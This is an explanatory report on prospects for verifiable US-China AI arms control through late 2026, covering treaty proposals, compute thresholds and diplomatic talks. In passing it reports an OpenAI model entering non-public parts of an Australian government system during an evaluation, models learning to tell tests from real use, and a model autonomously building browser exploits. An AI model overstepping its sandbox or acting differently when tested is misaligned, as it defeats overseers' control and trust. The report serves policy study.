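# AI arms control between the United States and China: whether it can be verified and what domestic law it needs

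## What an AI agreement between the United States and China would involve

AI arms control between the United States and China would require the two countries to agree on rules for the most capable artificial intelligence and check that each follows them. The rules might cover safety tests before a company releases a model, warnings about dangerous incidents, or limits on how large a model anyone may train. As of December 2026, no such agreement was in force. The two governments had opened a dialogue on AI after their presidents met in Beijing that May, and later agreed on a channel for incident warnings, but they had not announced any way to verify each other's conduct.

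### How a company makes and uses a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Making one starts with specialised chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Developers install thousands of them in data centres and link them to work on a single calculation. A model's compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run it. A rule could apply as early as this stage, for instance by requiring owners to register their chips.

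The next step is the training run, a computation that often lasts weeks or months. The model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. When the network makes a mistake on the training data, the software adjusts those strengths slightly, and it repeats this over an enormous body of text, images and other material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The run produces a very long list of numbers, called the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. A state could require developers to declare runs above a certain amount of compute before they start, or it could forbid such runs. That amount is called a training threshold.

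Developers usually keep training a model after the first large run. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, a further-trained version of its July model Kimi K3 (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from this later training, and from letting models use more compute when they answer, rather than from making models bigger. A threshold that covered only the first run would therefore miss a growing part of what makes a model capable.

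Before releasing a model, the developer can run safety tests, which check the model for dangerous abilities or conduct, or check the safeguards around it. One common kind measures whether the model can find and exploit flaws in software. The results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and according to the same report, models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

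Companies often release a model in steps. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). By October anyone could download it. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). During those twelve days Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model. After 4 November it was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its weights, and a rule about its release would have come too late.

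Running a model for users also takes chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had outgrown its computing capacity. While a model is running, a government could require its operator to watch for misuse and keep records. Developers already spread safeguards over training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less harm, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

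### Arms control, and the work of checking it

In arms control, states that might one day fight each other agree to limit their weapons or share information about them. Each side agrees because it expects to gain more from the other's restraint than it loses by its own. The strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described arms control in 1961 as an enlargement of military strategy, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies this point to AI.

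Some people want the talks between Washington and Beijing to avoid the arms control approach. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a regular exchange between technical experts, in which each country would show the other how it tests AI models and reduces their risks. Neither country would make its own conduct depend on what the other did, so the exchange would need no inspectors. Verification becomes necessary when one country restrains itself in return for the other's restraint.

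Checking starts with monitoring, or collecting evidence about what a party is doing. A state can do part of this alone, using its own satellites, sensors and intelligence services, which diplomats call national technical means. The rest requires the other side's cooperation, such as opening a site to visitors or handing over a data centre's logs. Engineers are also working on attestation, in which a chip or computer produces a cryptographically signed statement about what it has run.

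Verification means judging from that evidence whether the party is keeping the agreement. Monitoring can produce evidence that does not settle the question. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a nuclear test ban in the early 1960s, instruments could record a tremor, but seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Better monitoring would have reduced that doubt, but someone still had to decide how much doubt was tolerable, and Daley argues that this decision was political.

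An agreement would also involve enforcement, the response to a breach. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious violation and what its consequences would be, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets. Timing matters a great deal for AI, because if monitors discover a forbidden training run only after the company has finished the model and copied it, they can no longer prevent either.

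### Promises to tell, to test and to limit

How much checking an agreement needs depends on what the parties promise. The least demanding promise is to share information. Each government might, for example, inform the other before one of its companies starts a training run above an agreed threshold. Development would continue as before, but each side would have less reason to fear a surprise from the other. The incident channel, the agreed line by which Washington and Beijing would warn each other of serious AI incidents, is another promise of this kind. A government breaks such a promise by failing to report, so a monitor has to search for unreported runs or incidents.

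A promise to test goes further, because it requires companies to do something they might otherwise skip. For example, both countries could require every developer to test, before releasing a new model, whether it can break into a company's network without human help. To check compliance, each country would want to know whether the other's testers examined the same model that the company released, and whether they made a serious attempt to bring out its abilities. Counting chips would be of little help with either question.

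The most demanding promise is to limit AI development. Both countries could ban training runs above a threshold, or require companies to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Such a wait would be a form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can keep up. A company that obeys a limit gives up a model it could have had, and a rival that cheats may get that model first, so both sides have more reason to worry about cheating than they would under a duty to report.

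An agreement can combine these promises. Daley's test case prohibits any run above a threshold unless the developer declares it and accepts monitoring. The purpose of this prohibition is to provide warning, so development may continue as long as it can be observed. Daley calls an agreement that provides warning weaker than one that caps what models can do, and thinks it is most plausible when neither country can be sure that a lead will last.

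### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

The most capable publicly available models are American, and their developers keep the weights private. Chinese companies mostly publish their weights, so the strongest models that anyone can download are Chinese. Several groups have measured how far these trail the leading American models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest open-weight score, 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

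Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights. It has grown daily since and will keep growing until the next strong open-weight release. Measured to the day Moonshot first sold the model as a service, the lag was about 52 days. That is arguably the fairer measure of what a Chinese company could build, while the later date is more relevant to what the public could download.

The gap looks larger in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index of models' cybersecurity skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on this index with a score of 160. That score falls between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The best closed models scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The British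 government's AI Security Institute used different tests on the earlier GLM-5.2 and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for older open-weight models.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading models in general abilities by an average of four months since January. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang estimates that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. Raschka, Epoch and AISI all measured models that outsiders can use, and Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap between the best American and the best Chinese laboratory could therefore be larger or smaller than any of these figures, though all of them are in months. If the gap remains that short, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed American model will be available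 to anyone with enough chips well within a year, and rules that bind only American companies would gain about that much time.

The American lead in compute is far wider. About 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one and considers it a more important American advantage than a few months' lead in research. China's share is about 18 per cent if chips are counted instead of compute, the Taiwanese journalist 何映辰 (2026) reported from Epoch's data in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*. This share is higher because Chinese companies rely more heavily on weaker chips, partly as a result of American restrictions on chip sales to China.

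### Why AI is harder to control than missiles

Daley borrows a comparison from the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and is hard to mistake for anything else, so the other side can watch it from a distance. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who wants to know which must closely examine the operations of what may be a legitimate business.

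AI lies somewhere between the two. A big data centre is hard to hide because it needs a lot of power and cooling. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported Epoch's count of just over 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026. Three of the 60 largest were in China. So few sites would be easier to monitor, but they accounted for only about 27 per cent of the world's AI compute, so most of the chips were elsewhere.

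Chips inside a data centre are hard to monitor because, like a fermenter, they can have both civilian and military uses. The same cluster may serve paying customers, scientific research, intelligence analysis and a military programme. A monitor checking that a training run stayed below a threshold may ask how the operator connects its chips and what they have been calculating, and the answers could also reveal which sites do national security work.

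Private firms own most of the data centres and models that an AI agreement would cover, whereas governments owned the missiles they agreed to limit and could order their own forces to dismantle them. Daley writes that states would make the agreement, but laboratories, cloud providers and chip manufacturers would have to do much of the work of carrying it out, each with its own secrets and reasons to cooperate or not.

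Because a model's weights are a file, no one can prove that the last copy has been deleted, whereas a state can cut up a missile in front of witnesses. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed one. AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In an experiment at Epoch, researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that its makers had published but not yet delivered to users. Bogaart and colleagues reported that the model, working offline and without human input, turned the fixes into attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. No later agreement between Washington and Beijing could take that ability away from people who have already downloaded the model.

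Any agreement therefore has to address whether each government can check, well enough and soon enough, that the other is complying. It also has to address what each government must first be able to require of its own companies through implementing legislation, the domestic law that makes companies and officials do what an international agreement promises.

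## What the two governments have agreed so far

Since November 2023 the United States and China have agreed to hold talks about AI, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two presidents also agreed in November 2026 that humans should take part in major military decisions. None of these promises limits what AI either country can build.

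### Talks and a nuclear statement, 2023–2024

In early November 2023, the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most advanced AI could do serious harm. Two weeks later, on 15 November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their officials would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Each government could easily check whether the other attended, but the agreement did not require either of them to do anything after the talks.

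The officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, a technology official on Biden's National Security Council, led the American delegation with Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. The Americans had sent technology specialists, while Yang's job was to manage relations with the United States. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their access to technology, which Washington had said beforehand it would not negotiate. The meeting produced no joint statement.

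In August 2024 the two governments agreed to hold a second round of talks at a suitable time, but they had not held it when Biden left office in January 2025. Neither gave a public reason. A likely one is their dispute over technology restrictions, which Beijing wanted the talks to cover and Washington did not. Relations were also poor in general, and in July 2024 China had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

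At their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. It had been US policy since the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the new element was China's agreement. The leaders also called for prudence and responsibility in military AI but did not say what that would rule out.

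Each president and his military command would have to carry out the nuclear promise, and an outsider would struggle to detect a breach. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but the picture will not show whether a person or a program gives the order to fire. The promise is believable mainly because neither leader has an obvious reason to hand that decision to software. It is also narrow. A president might have ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate, with a program's analysis of radar data as his only evidence that missiles are on the way. He would still be in control in the sense of the Lima statement, even though the program's output may have largely determined his decision.

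### The "safety pact" reported in May 2026

In his second term, Donald Trump first met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. China's account of the meeting listed AI among the fields where the two countries could work together. The two leaders met again in Beijing in May 2026, and some news aggregators reported that they had signed an AI "safety pact" there.

The official American summary of the Beijing summit does not support the claim that an AI agreement was signed there. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and two new bodies called the Board of Trade and the Board of Investment. It does not mention AI. The summary is detailed enough to include poultry imports, so it is unlikely to have left out a signed agreement on AI. In their September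 texts, both governments presented an AI dialogue as something new and did not refer to an earlier pact, which also counts against the claim. The two presidents may well have discussed AI in Beijing without signing an agreement.

### The Washington summit of September 2026

Trade officials prepared the next step. On 20 September, three days before Xi began a state visit to the United States, Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. They discussed AI alongside trade (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent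 focused on creating a channel for incident warnings.

After the summit, each government published a list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American passage on AI. The Chinese passage is the seventh point in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

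| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | risks and benefits of SI | risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | no such agreement |

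The two passages are almost identical apart from the terms, so officials had probably settled the wording together. The word "next" in both makes sense if officials counted the New York session as the first exchange.

Trump wants all American documents to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Chinese officials kept saying "AI". Trump uses his term for the technology as a whole, but researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. The difference could matter if one side owes the other a warning. If criminals used an open-weight model to shut down a hospital's computers, that would clearly be an AI incident, but an official who preferred to keep quiet could argue that superintelligence wasn't involved.

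China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told reporters that the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Neither his own ministry's list nor the American passage on AI contains that promise. Wang also said that the two countries should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, probably a complaint about American restrictions on chip sales. Trump agreed to the warning channel but said that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

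The Chinese list also includes an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum is not specifically about AI, but if one country's model accidentally broke into the other's military network, officers there might mistake the intrusion for an attack and would want to reach their counterparts quickly. Neither government has explained how the memorandum and the AI channel would fit together.

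### What an incident warning would involve

Bessent has said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. Little else is public. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said who would staff a channel for these alerts, which incidents they would have to report, or what should happen after a warning. Berkowitz had raised much the same doubts in September.

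Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was in fact a teletype line. The 1963 memorandum that created the link specified the equipment and the cable route. In 1971 Washington and Moscow also agreed to notify each other at once of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate one of their own nuclear weapons and so risk starting a war. Washington and Beijing have published nothing comparable for AI.

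An incident from June 2026 shows why a reporting threshold is hard to set. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. EconoTimes reported that the company had found no sign that the model reached individual patients' records. Entering a foreign government's system without permission sounds serious, but the model apparently did little damage, and none to China. Under a low threshold, Washington would have to report events like this one, and Beijing could learn from each report what American models can do and where their safeguards fail. Under a high threshold, officials might wait for proof of serious harm, and by then a warning would be less useful.

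Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes, that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Telling the other side only that a model has escaped its test environment would not remove that danger. The recipient would also need to know which systems the model might reach and whether anyone had stopped it, and would have to believe what it was told.

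Checking compliance is harder still. A year without reports through the channel could mean that there were no serious incidents or that one government concealed them. The other government would find out only from a victim, a company's disclosure or its own intelligence services. OpenAI's disclosure was public, so Beijing could read about the Australian incident without any channel. The channel would be most useful for incidents that a government or company would rather hide, but those are also the hardest to discover if they go unreported.

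### Bessent's plan to compare safety tests

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit, that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they make sure people stay in charge of the technology, The Straits Times reported. This was the first time either government had publicly connected the dialogue with safety testing.

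The statement described what Washington expected, and China's published summary of the dialogue does not mention testing. Exchanging practices would also require fairly little of either side. American officials might explain how testers try to get a model to break into a computer network, and Chinese officials might describe their own procedure. Neither side would be promising to test a particular model, to show the results, or to hold back a model that did badly. Each could compare the other's description with published documents but would still not know whether companies followed the procedure.

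Bessent did not say who would take part. Treasury and trade officials have led the work so far, and they would need to bring in people who test models. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said cooperation might begin with sharing limited, nonsensitive technical information, but he warned that distrust between the governments could hinder it.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

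Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted the two positions.

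Trump's and Xi's positions are compatible on the steps already agreed. The two governments can warn each other of incidents and compare testing methods without adopting a global rule, so Trump can support both steps and still reject international regulation. A shared duty to test models before release, or a limit on training, would be much harder to reconcile with what he said. Xi's call for coordination was more welcoming but very general. He named no rule that China would accept and offered no information about Chinese models.

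The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, a result that Xinhua had not reported. He counted it among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the principle in varying terms. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved.

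These versions would allow different things. If a commander sent out a swarm of armed drones that then chose their own targets, the attack would comply with a promise about launching, because a human launched it. A promise to involve humans in any military decision would forbid the same attack unless someone also approved the targets. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved", and he did not say who in either military would put the agreement into effect or how it would be checked. An observer watching the drones from outside could not tell whether a person had approved each strike.

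Beijing has confirmed less than Bessent announced. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but omits military decisions, the dialogue and the incident channel. Governments choose what to put in such accounts, so the omission does not prove Bessent wrong, and his description is consistent with Xi's remark. Still, the evidence for the military agreement of 2026 is one American official's description of a private conversation. After the Lima meeting, by contrast, both governments published the nuclear promise, so anyone could hold either of them to the same wording.

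The claim that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI has even weaker support. It comes from *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an item on the news aggregator BigGo Finance without details of the guardrails. Xinhua reported no such agreement. The phrase may loosely describe the military agreement, which according to AsiaOne included human involvement "and other safeguards" that Bessent did not specify.

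### The missing November session and the Miami summit

Both September texts included a promise of another exchange on AI by the end of November. It is unclear whether that exchange took place. EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not announced a date for it as of 17 November, and Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a session of the dialogue.

The two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange. The Korea Times had expected this in September, and Bessent said before leaving for China that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. But an Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), had described a separate "AI-specific dialogue" due in November. If the presidents' conversation was the exchange, the comparison of testing methods that Bessent wanted has probably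 not begun, since two heads of state are unlikely to have discussed such details.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects them to settle tariff cuts on some $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of their tariff truce. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view". The officials who negotiate tariffs have also handled the AI dialogue, so a quarrel over trade could easily delay it. But a trade deal would give both sides a reason to keep meeting, and Bessent and He Lifeng could use those meetings to decide who answers the incident channel and what counts as an incident.

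## What has been proposed, from shared warnings to limits on training

American researchers have proposed agreements with China that range from regular meetings between technical experts to a worldwide ban on large training runs. The modest ones would be non-binding and need no inspectors, while the most demanding would have each country send inspectors into the other's data centres.

### Comparing methods

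MacCarthy and Schonander make the least demanding proposal, an exchange of technical practice. Experts from government agencies would meet often to discuss a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would explain how they test models before release, for instance by red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its failures. Between meetings, either side might contact the other about something urgent.

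MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal would involve no bargain, so there would be nothing to verify. They take the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model. In their view, each government already had its own reasons for keeping humans in control of the weapons, so the two negotiated only when and how to announce the statement. If Chinese officials described a test that no Chinese company had run, the United States would have learned something false but given up nothing in exchange.

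MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip export controls and Chinese access to restricted American models out of the talks. They would also avoid pressing China to stop publishing model weights, because Beijing would see the pressure as an attempt to hold its companies back. The experts could still discuss how to make open-weight models safer, which MacCarthy and Schonander consider an unsolved technical problem.

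Others had already proposed more ambitious measures. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some limits on AI development in China and modest limits on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the two governments define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ideas are premature, but they accept that red lines might follow once the two sides trust each other more.

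They worry about who attends the talks. They think the 2024 talks in Geneva failed because the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats, which let the discussion drift into politics and trade. That drift could easily happen again, since finance and trade officials led the New York session in September 2026.

### A warning line and a definition of danger

Ten days before that session, a left-leaning Washington think tank published a list of five results it wanted from the talks. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the governments:

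- open an "AI red phone" for urgent safety warnings
- define what counts as a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, serious enough to require slower development
- set up a working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations to discuss pacing
- commit to publishing their latest research on controlling models and on alignment, meaning how to make a model do what its developers intend
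- have Trump and Xi issue a joint statement of concern about losing control of AI

The phrase "genuine security threat" came from a post by China Central Television, the state broadcaster, that many readers took as Beijing's conditions for the talks. The broadcaster asked for a distinction between such threats and ordinary technological competition, and wanted Washington to prove first that any rules would apply equally to American companies. The Center reports a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities, and its working group would try to find out what that meant.

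Defining a threat would be hard. Most people would agree that a model attacking a hospital on its own is one. But if a Chinese company published the weights of a model that is very good at hacking, Washington might well call that a threat, while Beijing might call it competition. The Center concedes that either side could always find a reason to reject a definition, and suggests starting with a narrow one.

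The publication pledge could be only partly verified, because outsiders can read what a company publishes but cannot see what it holds back. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might gain even if China broke the pledge, because Chinese developers could build the American methods into their open-weight models, making those models safer for people everywhere. This is a good argument for publishing research that only makes models safer. It is weaker for methods that also make models more useful, such as a better way of getting them to follow instructions, because publishing those would help a competitor.

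The governments soon agreed on a version of the warning line. In the passages on AI that they published, they did not define a threat or promise to publish research. On 8 September, Bessent had already dismissed a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Before the talks, American officials had suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report that the Center quotes. That would have placed the burden on companies, and the Center considered it insufficient.

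### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

The Center took the idea of pacing from "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter.

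The signatories warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that models might then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, said they did not want a pause. They wanted the option of one, because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals.

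The letter's signatories did not specify what form pacing would take. It could mean smaller training runs, less use of AI in research, or longer waits between models. They also did not say who would decide to slow down, on what evidence, or for how long. They mentioned competition between countries but did not name China. Dean Ball, who signed as an OpenAI employee, wrote separately that the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

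This vagueness probably helped the letter attract signatures. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the wording because people could sign even if they disagreed about how serious the danger was and whether it was time to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, thought it too soft, complaining that a phrase like "address emerging risks" could refer to recent hacking incidents or to the replacement of humanity. The letter is good evidence that many people in the industry want the ability to slow down, but not that they would accept any particular limit. Only a minority of staff had signed by publication day. A count from that day, which thezvi reproduced and which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, put the share at 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its DeepMind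 laboratory.

### Shared guidelines, with verification to follow

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tried to define pacing precisely. Under its proposal, the government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving existing models to more customers or making further automation safer. The company could still use all its chips, and AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

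IFP recommends that the United States and China use their dialogue to write common guidelines for managing the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities. It also recommends that they begin discussing which verification technologies they would use, and whether each would inspect the other or leave inspection to a third party. There is some precedent for the guidelines, since companies from both countries signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The guidelines would not be binding, and verification would become necessary only if the governments later turned a threshold into a commitment.

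The tools to verify an agreement would take time to build, so the Institute for Progress wants the United States to start now. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, would lead a consortium with industry and build a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify. Intelligence agencies would look for ways to monitor computing abroad without the other side's help.

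IFP also wants other countries involved, because American and Chinese developers both use a lot of compute abroad. The White House has asserted, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand. If that is right, inspectors who visited only data centres in China would have missed the training run behind the best Chinese model of the time.

IFP acknowledges that the evidence for the underlying danger is incomplete. Anthropic's tests suggested that its recent models were improving faster than the earlier trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no acceleration as of August 2026. The two governments would struggle to agree on a threshold for dangerous acceleration if they could not agree on whether AI was accelerating.

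Another part of IFP's plan, tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, might also hurt the dialogue. IFP thinks the controls could raise the American advantage in compute from about ten to one to more than a hundred to one, and expects this to give Washington more time and leverage. Beijing might offer more if it fell further behind, but it could equally conclude that the safety talks were another way to keep it behind. For this reason, MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the talks separate from the chip controls.

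### Opening the laboratories to each other

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, a scenario in which Washington and Beijing delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the other was doing. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that would give both countries time to become confident that their systems are safe.

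According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. The 99 per cent must include many fairly small sites, since the very largest data centres hold only about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that monitoring can reveal a breach but cannot give either state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the essential verification systems do not exist yet.

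### A treaty to stop superintelligence

MIRI's researchers want to stop progress towards superintelligence altogether, possibly for decades, because they think it would probably escape human control and could kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote fifteen articles of treaty text, borrowing heavily from nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. Every member state would have to impose the rules on its own companies and researchers. The treaty would set these limits on training:

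| Arithmetic operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Report the run beforehand, with all code and data, and use only approved techniques |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³, in further training of an existing model | Forbidden |

The ban would cover training runs of a size that companies already carry out. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models above the limit in mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them heavily. The treaty's technical body could exempt work it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

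The text is inconsistent about the middle band of training runs. The article requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before training starts, but the commentary describes only a duty to report. Requiring approval would give each government a veto over medium-sized training runs in the other's country.

### Sixteen chips

To make the training limits enforceable, each state would have to declare every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip the draft uses as its unit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them into declared facilities, and would update their registers at least every 90 days. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and operators would have to switch off any chips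 whose use the monitors could not adequately check.

The number 16 comes from calculating how long training runs would take. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so 10²² operations would take a little over a week and 10²⁴ would take two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore avoid reporting a small run, but a forbidden one would be very slow. The limit on retraining existing models is easier to evade. The same chips would reach 10²³ operations in about 73 days, so someone could download an open-weight model and break that rule in under three months on hardware they did not have to declare.

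Scher and colleagues propose limiting the compute used to train a model. They would have preferred to limit what the trained model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find and clusters of fewer than 100 quite difficult. They call their numbers guesses that need further study.

### Limits on research

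A limit on compute would lose its effect if researchers kept finding ways to train the same model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues assume the number of operations needed falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would then fall below the 10²⁴ limit in about two years. IFP thinks efficiency may be growing at least tenfold a year, in which case the model would fall below the limit in one year or less.

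The treaty would therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose models, training spread across many sites, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. A technical office would decide whether states must monitor or ban each kind of research. A ban would cover funding, teaching and publishing as well as the research itself. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

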